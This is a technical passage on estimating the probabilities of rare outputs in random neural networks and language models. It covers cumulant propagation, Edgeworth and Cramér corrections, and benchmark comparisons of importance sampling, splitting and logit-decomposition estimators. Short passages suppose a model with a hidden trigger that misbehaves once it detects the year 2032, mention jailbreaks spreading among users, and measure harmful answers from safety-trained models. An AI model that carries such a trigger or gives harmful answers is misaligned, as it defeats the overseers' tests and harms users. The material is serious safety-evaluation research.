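The general theorems give weaker guarantees than the table because K must be a whole number. For a required mean squared error of ε², the basic version takes time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The compact version takes time of order n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². For example, if the required error is just below n⁻², we need K = 3, and the compact version takes time of order n³, while sampling takes about n⁴.

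The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with about 17 billion samples to establish the true values. At width 256, the compact versions needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. For networks with eight, the compact versions with K = 4 did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse, much as extra terms of a Cramér series can when n is small. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The methods are often slower than sampling in running time, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise the code.

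### Width divided by depth

The theorems treat the depth as a constant. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, measured in units of the output's variance, the mean squared error is at most

c_K · (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. The error then depends on n and L only through n/L, which takes the place of the number of summands. It is 64 for four hidden layers of width 256 and 21 for twelve.

The evidence for the conjecture is a heuristic argument and an experiment at width 256 with up to 12 hidden layers, in which the error grew roughly like L^K at the larger depths. The conjecture concerns the error in estimating a mean, so it doesn't establish that the tail of a network resembles that of a sum of n/L independent contributions. Still, the fourth cumulant over random weights depends on the same ratio. It is about 15L/n, and the factor of 15 shows that the ratio gives only the order of magnitude.

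Depth is a weakness of the method relative to sampling, whose error doesn't increase with depth. ARC lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem, and in 2026 it ran a public competition with 32-layer networks. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tries to keep the propagated moments stable over that many layers. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, keeps means, second moments and part of the third cumulants, and trains a model to make up for what the propagation leaves out. Both are self-published competition entries written with AI assistance, so they are weak evidence about the method's limits.

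### The rare-event test

To test estimates of small probabilities, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They ran the compact algorithm with K = 3 on 205 random networks and grouped the results into seven ranges of true probability, each spanning a factor of ten. Within each range, they divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability to get a relative error.

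The threshold of 3 is in raw units, so its distance from the mean in standard deviations varies from neuron to neuron. With weights of variance 2/n in every layer, a neuron at this depth of a very wide network has a standard deviation of about 0.89 over inputs. Its mean over inputs depends on the weights and varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The threshold is therefore 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for a neuron with mean zero but 5.8 for one with mean −2.2, so the probability of exceeding it varies widely between neurons.

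The computation was comparable to running N = 5,695 samples. The next table gives the distances at which a Gaussian would have the same tail probability.

| True probability | Gaussian distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 | below this, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero |
| 1/(100N), or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 | relative error under 30 per cent |
| 1/(10,000N), or 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 | the advantage over all other methods ends just short of here |

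ARC is slightly more cautious in its own summary, where it says the error is "sometimes" under 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. At those probabilities, plain sampling with N samples has a relative error of about 1,000 per cent, and it would need about 6.3 million samples, or 1,100 times N, to reduce the error to 30 per cent.

One of the other methods in the comparison estimated each neuron's mean and variance from samples and then assumed a Gaussian tail. Propagating the mean and variance instead gave similar results, so most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Another method also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better, but not as well as full cumulant propagation.

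Sampling noise explains much of that last gap. With 5,695 samples, an estimated skewness has a standard error of about 0.03. At 4.6 standard deviations, the skewness correction is about 16 times the skewness, so this noise alone changes the estimated probability by about 50 per cent. Cumulant propagation computes the skewness from the weights, so it has no sampling noise.

### Does the theory predict this success?

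The theorems don't predict it. They cover only polynomial activations, which excludes the threshold function, and like the Berry–Esseen bound, they limit only the absolute error. If we ignore the constant, K = 3 and n = 256 give a typical error of n^(−3/2), or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is about 140 times a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, so even if the theorems did apply, an estimate could satisfy them and still give no useful information.

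A better explanation comes from the last step of the algorithm. For a threshold x standard deviations above a neuron's mean, the third Hermite coefficient of the threshold function contains the factor φ(x)H₂(x), where φ now denotes the Gaussian density. The third cumulant therefore changes the estimated probability by

κ₃φ(x)H₂(x)/6,

with κ₃ the skewness of the neuron's input. This is exactly the first Edgeworth correction. Because it contains the Gaussian density, it shrinks along with the tail, so a small error in κ₃ produces only a modest relative error in the probability. The estimated fourth cumulant enters in the same way.

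The last step thus has the same limits as an Edgeworth expansion. Its corrections must be small relative to the Gaussian tail, and their size depends on constants that the theory doesn't give. At 4.6 standard deviations, the fourth-cumulant correction, relative to the Gaussian tail, is roughly 17 times κ₄. If κ₄ were 1/256, the correction would be about 7 per cent, and if κ₄ were ten times larger, it would be about 70 per cent. These figures double at 5.5 standard deviations. For comparison, n^(1/4) is 4 at width 256, and (n/L)^(1/4) is only 2.8 with four layers. The test therefore reaches distances at which the Gaussian needs corrections, but a few of them may still be enough.

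It stays well below √n, which is 16, where deviations would be in the large-deviation zone. But the method fails much earlier. Wu and colleagues found that at sufficiently small probabilities, none of the methods was significantly better than guessing zero. Putting the same cumulants into the exponent, as the Cramér series does, might improve the method and would at least rule out negative probabilities.

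### Why trained networks are different

Everything so far assumes random weights. Independent weights with random signs make the higher cumulants cancel or average out, whereas training selects weights for their combined effect. Training could, for example, produce a neuron that receives a very large input only when several features occur together in the data. If that happens for one in a million examples, the neuron's distribution has a rare separate mode like the one discussed earlier, which hardly affects the third and fourth cumulants but determines the far tail.

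Wu and colleagues made a first attempt at training with these estimates. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation with K = 2 in place of sampled losses. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with comparable computation. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

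In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman explains the difficulty for a simpler network, with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. He writes that in the worst case the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, so dropping the high-order ones might not give a good approximation. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) also expects trained models to be much harder, because an algorithm that doesn't sample has to find all the structure that training created.

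ARC gives the same reason for not yet applying its method to trained networks. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but after training, specific higher-order deviations can become much more important. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC therefore hopes to give the algorithm extra information, updated at every training step, about which ones to track.

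## In which regime do a language model's rare outputs fall?

The evidence so far doesn't settle which regime describes a language model's rare outputs. A Gaussian fit fails badly even for rare single tokens in small models, but the failure has several possible causes. The answer also depends on what we treat as random and what we count as a summand.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then either outputs the token with the highest logit or draws one at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely to be drawn. To produce longer outputs, it adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

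### The input, the sampled tokens or both

If the model always picks the highest logit, its output is a fixed function of its input, and only the input can be random. The probability of a rare output therefore depends on the input distribution as well as on the model. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built several artificial prompt distributions and estimated how often twelve models, two of them frontier models, gave extremely long or repetitive responses. The estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

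We can also fix the prompt and let the sampled tokens vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* for events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given query.

In deployment both vary, and the overall failure probability is an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the model fail 10 per cent of the time and no other prompt makes it fail. The overall probability is 10⁻⁷, the same as if every prompt led to failure once in ten million runs. But the estimate for a single typical prompt would be zero if the risk is concentrated and 10⁻⁷ if it is spread evenly.

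### Candidates for n

A logit is a weighted sum over the coordinates of the model's final activation vector, so the model's width is an obvious candidate for n. The activation vector is also a sum of contributions from the layers. If each input token shifted the logit by a separate amount, the logit would also be a sum over input tokens. For a generated text, the natural sum is its log-probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the probability of a completion as a product with one factor per token, so the log-probability has one term per token.

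| Candidate for n | Example | n^(1/6) | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a large model | 4,096 | 4.0 | 64 |
| Width of a small model | 512 | 2.8 | 23 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Layers | 32 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Input tokens | 30 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

The regime of a six-standard-deviation event depends on what n counts. If n is the number of coordinates in a large model, six is well below √n, and for 4,096 fair plus-or-minus-one contributions the Gaussian approximation at that distance is accurate to about 3 per cent. If n is 30 input tokens, six is above √n, and 30 such contributions cannot add up to six standard deviations.

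A failure usually isn't a threshold on the log-probability of the output tokens, and an improbable text can be harmless. Yang and colleagues allow for both abrupt failures at one point and failures that build up through small shifts over the whole text. If any one of 1,000 tokens can cause the failure, with probability 10⁻¹² each, the probabilities add up to about 10⁻⁹, as in the single-big-jump regime. Failures that build up gradually are closer to the collective route.

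### Failures in a stream of queries

The regime is much clearer for the number of failures among many queries. If each of N independent queries fails with a small probability p, the number of failures is approximately Poisson with mean Np. As with the insurance claims, whether a Gaussian describes the count depends on Np, not on N alone.

A billion queries with a failure probability of one in a billion produce one failure on average. The chance of no failures is 37 per cent, and the chance of at least five is 0.37 per cent. Five failures is four standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian approximation underestimates the chance of reaching it by a factor of more than 100. To keep the skewness error below ten per cent at three standard deviations, the expected number of failures, Np, has to be about 2,000, which requires two trillion queries at this failure rate.

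The same limit applies to measuring p by brute force. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate this limit for reference probabilities measured from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs. An event with probability 10⁻⁷ occurs about 430 times, which gives a relative standard error of 4.8 per cent. At 10⁻⁹, the event occurs only 4.3 times on average, and the relative standard error is 48 per cent.

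If queries fail together, the Gaussian can be inaccurate even when the expected count is large. Suppose the expected number of failures is 1,000, but p is either half or one and a half times its average for everyone, depending on whether a new way of tricking the model spreads among users. The standard deviation of the count is then about 500, compared with 32 if queries failed independently. The count falls near either 500 or 1,500, and the two groups would stay separate even with more queries.

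For independent queries, the count is easy to analyze once we know p. Finding p for a single query is hard and requires a theory of what happens inside the model.

### A calculation from the width alone

Researchers have mostly tested methods on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. For a Gaussian variable, these events lie 4.3 to 6.0 standard deviations from the mean. Skewness begins to matter at around n^(1/6) standard deviations, which is 4 at width n = 4,096. The whole range is just beyond that point and far below √n, which is 64.

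To estimate the correction, suppose the 4,096 contributions are independent and as skewed as exponential waiting times. At six standard deviations, the skewness term of the Cramér series is 1.13, which multiplies the Gaussian tail by about 3. The next term is −0.08, so correcting for skewness alone would give the probability to within about ten per cent. At width 512 the first three terms are 3.2, −0.63 and 0.13, so the series would still work with a few more cumulants.

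If this calculation were right, rare outputs would be easy to predict from a modest sample of ordinary ones. It assumes, however, that the coordinates are independent, that their tails are light and that the event is a threshold on a single sum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a trained model. (Even in a random network, depth reduces the effective number of summands below the width.)

### How many coordinates vary separately

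Training produces strong correlations between coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that in models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components (uncorrelated directions in activation space) account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance at those depths. Other models need hundreds of components at every depth to account for most of the variance.

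A single dominant component can keep the effective number of summands, n, small even when the width is large. If an independent component carries half the variance of a sum and has a fourth cumulant of 1, it adds 0.25 to the fourth cumulant of the sum. Unless other components cancel this, n is at most four. However, the component that dominates the activation vector may not dominate a particular logit, because the token's output weights may have little weight along that direction. The measurement therefore shows that n can be much smaller than the width, but it does not give n for a particular token.

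Even in the more favourable models, the few hundred components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and they may still share a random scale.

### Heavy-tailed activations

Some activations are far larger than the rest. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) traces interest in them to attempts to run models at low numerical precision, which failed when a few coordinates had extreme values. Later work called the most extreme cases "massive activations", which are coordinates that are very large for particular tokens while most others stay small. *Model Internal Sleuthing* finds values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B.

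These outliers are hard to remove. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. In both models, the outlier reappeared inside that channel, in a fixed coordinate at the start token. A large value that is nearly the same for every input shifts the mean of a logit but does not make extreme logits more common. Only outliers that vary with the input can put a model in the single-big-jump regime.

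A more direct test is to add many coordinates together and see whether the heavy tails survive. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse* (2026) examines random projections, which are randomly weighted sums of all the coordinates. The kurtosis (standardised fourth cumulant) of single coordinates predicted that of the projections with a correlation of 0.97. In layer 29 of ESM3, a language model for proteins, the kurtosis was 1.11 and the largest value in a sample was typically 8 standard deviations from the mean, nearly twice the Gaussian figure. This kurtosis corresponds to an effective number of summands of about 0.9. Summing a thousand independent coordinates of similar size would have removed almost all the kurtosis.

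But layer 8 of the same model was close to Gaussian, and there are conflicting results on how kurtosis changes with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports higher kurtosis in early layers than in deep ones. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds blocks of high kurtosis throughout models with standard attention, especially in the deeper layers. So it's not safe to assume that a layer has light or heavy tails without measuring it.

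Cramér's condition holds even for activations with high kurtosis, because there are only finitely many inputs of a given length and so every activation is bounded. But the bound may be far beyond any distance of interest, and the tail can then look like a power law throughout the relevant range, as it does for insurance claims with a very high cap.

The last normalisation step gives some protection against single jumps. The transformers in Wu and Hilton's experiments apply LayerNorm before computing the logits, subtracting the mean of the coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. This resembles self-normalising a sum. After LayerNorm and before any learned rescaling, no coordinate can exceed the square root of the width, which is about 23 at width 512. One coordinate can still decide the output if its weight for the token is unusually large.

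### One logit above all others

A token ranks first only if its logit exceeds every other logit. The vocabulary in these experiments has 48,262 tokens, so 48,261 inequalities must hold for a given token to rank first. Each inequality defines a half-space in the space of normalised activations, and the event that the token ranks first is the intersection of these half-spaces.

The shape of this region affects the probability even if the activations are exactly Gaussian. For example, two independent standard Gaussian variables both exceed 4 with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. The nearest point where both reach 4 is 5.66 standard deviations from the centre, and a single standard Gaussian variable exceeds that distance with probability 7.7 × 10⁻⁹. With thousands of conditions the discrepancy can be much larger, and no cumulant correction to a single logit would account for it.

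A token can also have the highest logit because the other logits are unusually low, so the relevant variable is the margin between its logit and the highest of the others. A maximum of many variables is generally not Gaussian, so the margin need not be Gaussian even if each logit is.

### Wu and Hilton's test

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers, all of width 512. They used eight input distributions, drawing each token independently to form inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes some of these distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and the words "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and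 10⁻⁵. They obtained the reference probabilities from 2³² random inputs and allowed each estimator about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. Even at a probability of 10⁻⁵, that many random inputs produce the target only 0.7 times on average.

These outputs are only mildly rare. The probabilities of all 48,262 tokens add up to 1, so the average token has a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than that of any target. A typical target is a token that seldom fits the context.

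The simplest estimator, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit on random inputs, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and uses it to estimate the probability that the target has the highest logit. It performed barely better than predicting the same optimal constant probability for every token.

Neither sampling noise nor a consistent bias can explain this result. With 65,536 Gaussian observations, the estimated mean and standard deviation would determine a tail probability at five standard deviations to within about 7 per cent. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output x by a curve axᶜ + b, fitted using the true probabilities. This could correct a constant factor or a constant exaggeration of the logarithm. The Gaussian fit still did poorly, so the distance to the threshold was a weak guide to which tokens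 were rarer.

Two other methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more likely, then reweights the results to recover the original probability. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) multiplies the probability of each input token by exp(s/T), where s is the token's average linear effect on the target's logit and T is a temperature. This is exponential tilting with the input tokens as summands. If the logit were a sum of separate token effects, the tilting would be the same transformation Cramér used. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead tilts by the logit of the whole input, so it can account for interactions between tokens.

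ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Alignment Research Center suggests that larger models are less well described by linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. A sum over input tokens is therefore a plausible first approximation for a one-layer model but becomes less accurate as layers are added.

The last method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), extrapolates from activations without searching for inputs that produce the target. It first whitens the activations, transforming them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then splits each activation vector into a component a in a direction that favours the target and a remainder b. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Finally, it counts how many of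 these give the target the highest logit.

QLD performed better than the Gaussian fit but worse than both importance-sampling methods. Its accuracy levelled off as the budget grew, which Wu and Hilton attributed to the independence assumption. A commenter in the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* considered this a negative result for "our agenda", though not a conclusive one, because the method inspired by that agenda had performed worse than the baseline.

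### Splitting in activation space

The ranking changed when Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in 2026. They corrected an error in the published QLD code, which improved its results, and scored the estimates without the fitted adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero, which the new scoring penalized heavily.

They also introduced a splitting method, which starts from 2,000 activation vectors and measures the target's margin over its strongest competitor for each one. It keeps the 40 per cent with the highest margins, copies them to restore the original number, and moves the copies at random without letting their margins fall below the cutoff. It repeats this until the target wins, then multiplies the fractions kept to estimate the probability. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 rounds, and 10⁻⁹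 takes about 23.

The random moves require an assumed distribution of activations, called the prior. Parulekar and Liu treat the whitened coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Its tail probability falls as the inverse fifth power of the distance from the mean.

The table shows their average losses under a score that penalises over- and underestimates about equally. Lower is better.

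| Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

Even the best of these results leaves large errors. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor m, the loss would be about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2). A loss of 17 corresponds to a factor of about 110, and a loss of 51 to a factor of about 750. A few very bad estimates can dominate the average, so typical errors are smaller. For two layers, the near tie becomes a lead for QLD when Parulekar and Liu leave out the targets with the least reliable reference probabilities.

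QLD has the lowest loss in all three models when the score penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate. For the one-layer model, its loss under this score is 7.9, compared with 670 for splitting. An auditor who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm might reasonably prefer QLD.

The overestimation is worst for the rarest tokens. In the one-layer model, QLD's loss under the balanced score rises from 14 for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 139 for those between 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the loss for splitting rises only from 13 to 18. Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's bias to its independence assumption, because whitening removes correlation but not other dependence. If large values of a rarely occur with helpful values of b in real text, recombining them creates winning activations that the model never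 produces.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the splitting method also treats the coordinates as independent and has less bias. A random scale shared by all activations also would not, on its own, explain why QLD overestimates. Large values of a and b would tend to occur together, so recombining them independently would underestimate the probability that a + b exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example with a variance of 0.5 or 1.5, recombining two equal parts would give about half the true probability at six standard deviations.

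### Evidence for heavy tails

Parulekar and Liu varied the tails of the prior in the two-layer model and counted how often the estimate was at least a thousand times too low, using 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal strings, this happened for 11 of the 12 tokens with a Gaussian prior, 6 with ten degrees of freedom, 1 with five and none with three. On the other two distributions, the choice of prior made little difference. Replacing the independent coordinates with a distribution that has a shared tail removed the one failure at five degrees of freedom.

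This support for heavy tails on hexadecimal strings may be weaker than it looks. The test counts only underestimates, so a prior whose tails are far too heavy would pass it. Also, the Student-t distribution in the published algorithm has scale 1, so its variance is 5/3 with five degrees of freedom and 3 with three, whereas the whitened coordinates have variance 1. If the experiment used this version, the heavier-tailed priors were also wider.

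The extra width could matter as much as the shape of the tail. For a Gaussian sum, a variance of 5/3 turns six standard deviations into 4.6 and raises the tail probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. This increase alone is larger than the factor of a thousand in the test. Comparing priors with equal variance would show how much of the improvement comes from the tails.

The shared-tail result depends on a single token, but sharing a tail can greatly change the probability of a large sum, even when each coordinate's own tail stays the same. If 512 Student-t coordinates are independent, with equal weight and variance 1, their sum stays close to Gaussian up to about 5.3 standard deviations. Beyond that, a large sum is more likely to come from a single large coordinate. If the coordinates share a tail, the sum is itself Student-t distributed, and its tail probability at six standard deviations is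 about 290,000 times the Gaussian value, however many coordinates are summed.

### Moderate deviation, single jump or separate mode

If rare outputs are moderate deviations, many coordinates or tokens each shift slightly towards the rare output, and a few cumulants give its probability. The naive width calculation and ITGIS's early success on small models support this view. The Gaussian fit's failure counts against the uncorrected Gaussian but does not rule out moderate deviations, because the fit used neither skewness nor the geometry of the winning region. Growing interactions between tokens are a more serious problem because they undermine the assumption that tokens contribute separately. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, ITGIS's loss triples between one layer and four.

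In the single-big-jump regime, one extreme coordinate or token would cause the rare output. Massive activations and heavy-tailed projections make this possible, and the experiments with different priors are consistent with it. But those experiments don't show that a single coordinate was extreme when the model produced the target. A shared tail would raise many coordinates together, which would require modeling their common scale instead of using the single-jump formula. Some of the extreme activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any actual text, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge.

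The remaining possibility is that rare outputs come from a separate mode, like the rare jump discussed earlier. This mode would be a small group of inputs or outputs on which the model behaves quite differently. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. One could not estimate the probability of that change by observing the model's ordinary behaviour.

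The empirical evidence for this reading mostly shows that search is difficult. Yang and colleagues report that a method that makes local changes to generated text found no examples of events with probability below about 10⁻⁵. They suggest that such a search has trouble reaching isolated modes. Importance sampling's estimates of zero for the rarest tokens may have a similar cause. But an event can be hard to find through small changes without forming a separate peak in the distribution of any score, and a better search may find it.

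In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Any particular code has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the code's probability immediately by treating the output as random. We can therefore infer little from a failed search about how small the probability is or which regime it belongs to.

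On present evidence, an uncorrected Gaussian fit to the logit gap is unreliable for rare tokens in these models. Heavy-tailed or dependent activations probably contribute to the far tail on at least some inputs, but no published experiment distinguishes a single jump from a shared scale. The single-token tests give the least support to the separate-mode explanation, though this may be due more to the tests' design than to how language models behave.

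### From single tokens to catastrophic behaviour

These results concern one output token in models with at most four layers, on inputs whose tokens are independent, so they do not show which regime catastrophic behaviour falls in. The Alignment Research Center notes that a developer worried about a specific token could block it with a filter. Dangerous behaviours are more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions, such as forming and carrying out a plan.

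The differences could shift the answer in either direction. A failure in a long plan may require many separate steps to go wrong, which would make it rarer than an error at any one step. But a single early decision may change every later step, in which case a thousand output tokens would contain only one relevant source of randomness. Safety training also selects against failures that developers can find, but may leave those that depend on unusual combinations of circumstances.

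Hidden triggers raise a further problem because their probability depends mostly on the inputs. The model in Hilton's example would almost never misbehave on text from 2026 but might do so constantly in 2032 with the same weights. The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of failure under an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least some small probability. This estimate could reveal the behaviour, but its size would depend on how much probability the chosen distribution gives the trigger.

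## How can data show which regime applies?

Two tests help to identify the regime. The first estimates the cumulants of the ordinary distribution and checks whether the effects of successive cumulants shrink at the distance of interest. It needs no rare events, but sampling error makes the estimates unreliable beyond the first few cumulants. The second checks whether rare events came from many small contributions or one large one. Ordinary sampling seldom finds such events, so this test requires methods that make them more frequent.

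### Do the cumulant terms shrink?

The first test requires a numerical score, such as a logit gap or a classifier's output, and a threshold that defines the event. Subtract the score's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that the threshold lies at distance x. Then estimate the cumulants of the standardised score and compute

κₖxᵏ/k! for k = 3, 4, 5, …

The Cramér series combines the non-Gaussian terms of the log moment generating function at t = x. If these terms shrink quickly, correcting the Gaussian approximation with the first one or two should be enough. If they stay about the same size or grow, no short correction is reliable.

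For the total of 10,000 exponential waiting times at six standard deviations, the correction terms are 0.72, 0.032 and 0.0016, so only the skewness correction matters. For the Gaussian with a jump of 10 that occurs once in a million draws, the terms are 0.036, 0.54, 6.5 and 65. The growing terms are a correct sign that the Gaussian approximation fails there, since the true tail is about a thousand times the Gaussian one.

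### How much data the test needs

Those figures use exact cumulants. With N samples of a nearly Gaussian score, estimating κₖ amounts to averaging the k-th Hermite polynomial of the score. That polynomial has variance k! under the Gaussian, so the estimate has a standard error of √(k!/N), and the error of the k-th term is about

xᵏ/√(k! N).

| Term | Error at x = 6 with a million samples | Samples for an error of 0.1 at x = 6 | Distance where the error reaches 0.1 with a million samples |
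|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 0.09 | 780,000 | 6.3 |
| k = 4 | 0.26 | 7 million | 4.7 |
| k = 5 | 0.71 | 50 million | 4.1 |
| k = 6 | 1.7 | 300 million | 3.7 |

A million samples are enough to detect the waiting times' skewness term of 0.72, but too few to show that the fourth term is negligible, because the error in estimating it is far larger than its true value of 0.032. The sixth term is uncertain by 1.7, which makes the probability uncertain by a factor of between five and six.

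In the last column, the error of the fourth term reaches 0.1 at 4.7 standard deviations, which is roughly where the largest of a million Gaussian samples lies. Beyond the range of the data, only the skewness is well determined.

Including more terms increases the sampling error. The squared errors of all the terms add up to almost exp(x²)/N, or 4 × 10¹⁵/N at six standard deviations. Counting events directly would give their probability to within ten per cent from about 10¹¹ samples. The test therefore needs less data than direct counting only if we stop after a few terms and assume that the rest are small.

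A separate mode violates that assumption, and the sample may contain no sign of it. A million draws from the Gaussian with the rare jump have a 37 per cent chance of containing no jump, and then every estimated term is zero to within its error. If one jump occurs, the estimated sixth term usually exceeds 20, more than ten times its standard error.

Heavy tails invalidate the error formula because the variance of an estimated skewness depends on the sixth moment, which is infinite for a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, for example. The estimate then jumps whenever a new record value occurs. One simple safeguard is to recompute the terms without the few largest observations and see how much they change.

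Many failures of language models have no useful score. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, for example, an automated judge gives each answer one of five marks, and the top two count as harmful. If the sample contains no harmful answer, the yes-or-no variable for harm has zero sample variance, so we can't standardise it.

### What the rare cases look like

The second test can work with very few cases. If half of all failures share a cause, the chance that none of ten independent failures has that cause is about one in a thousand. However, the cases must be representative or be weighted to correct for how we found them.

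The scores alone give a first clue, as these figures for a threshold at six standard deviations show.

| | Gaussian | Power-law tail, index 3 | Separate mode at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases between 5 and 6 for each case above 6 | 290 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Mean excess over 6 | 0.16 | 3 | 4 |

In a collective deviation, near misses vastly outnumber failures and the failures barely pass the threshold. With a heavy tail or a separate mode, near misses are relatively scarce and the typical failure is severe.

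The distinction is clearer if we can also observe the individual contributions. When 100 exponential waiting times with mean 1 total more than 200, they look like draws from the tilted distribution, with an average of about 2. The longest is typically about 10, or 5 per cent of the total. In the single-big-jump regime, one contribution supplies nearly all of the excess over the expected total.

A separate mode may also produce one dominant contribution. The sizes of these contributions cluster around a typical value, whereas those from a power law range from just above the threshold to many times as far out.

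A shared random scale can look like a collective deviation because it enlarges all the contributions together. The mean square of the contributions helps distinguish the two. In the earlier example, where the common variance is 0.5 or 1.5, the mean square is about 50 per cent above its average in nearly all cases beyond six standard deviations. If 10,000 independent Gaussian contributions reach the same distance, their mean square rises by only 0.4 per cent.

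For generated text, a natural quantity to track is the probability that the text so far will end in a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call this the prefix value function in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. If the overall failure probability is one in a million, it starts at 10⁻⁶ and ends at 1 in every text that fails. A rise in many small steps indicates that the failure built up gradually, while a jump from near 10⁻⁶ to near 1 at a single token means that one choice decided the outcome.

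This function is infeasible to compute exactly because there are too many possible outputs. Yang and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. But we can estimate the function along one failed text by cutting the text off at successive points and generating many new endings from each. The share of endings that fail estimates the function at that point, as long as its value is not too small.

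### Importance sampling for generated text

For generated text, importance sampling draws samples from an altered model, the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Averaging these weights over all samples, counting non-failures as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability, as long as the proposal can produce every failure the original model can.

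Two things determine its accuracy. Let r be the proportion of the proposal's texts that fail, and let χ² measure how unevenly the proposal covers the different failures, with 0 meaning that it preserves their relative frequencies. Yang and colleagues' variance formula implies that the squared relative error with N samples is

(1 − r + χ²)/(rN).

With 500 samples and r = 1/2, the relative error is 4.5 per cent when χ² = 0 and 63 per cent when χ² = 100, even though the proposal fails equally often in both cases.

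*Estimating Tail Risks* (April 2026) applied the method to 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. It first drew 10,000 ordinary random answers per request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

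The smallest reference value was 10⁻⁴, because the check excluded requests with no harmful answer in the 10,000 direct samples. That value rests on a single harmful answer, so its relative standard error is 100 per cent. The study also lists far smaller estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4 on one request. No independent evidence confirms such an estimate, and it could be too low if the proposal missed the most likely kind of failure.

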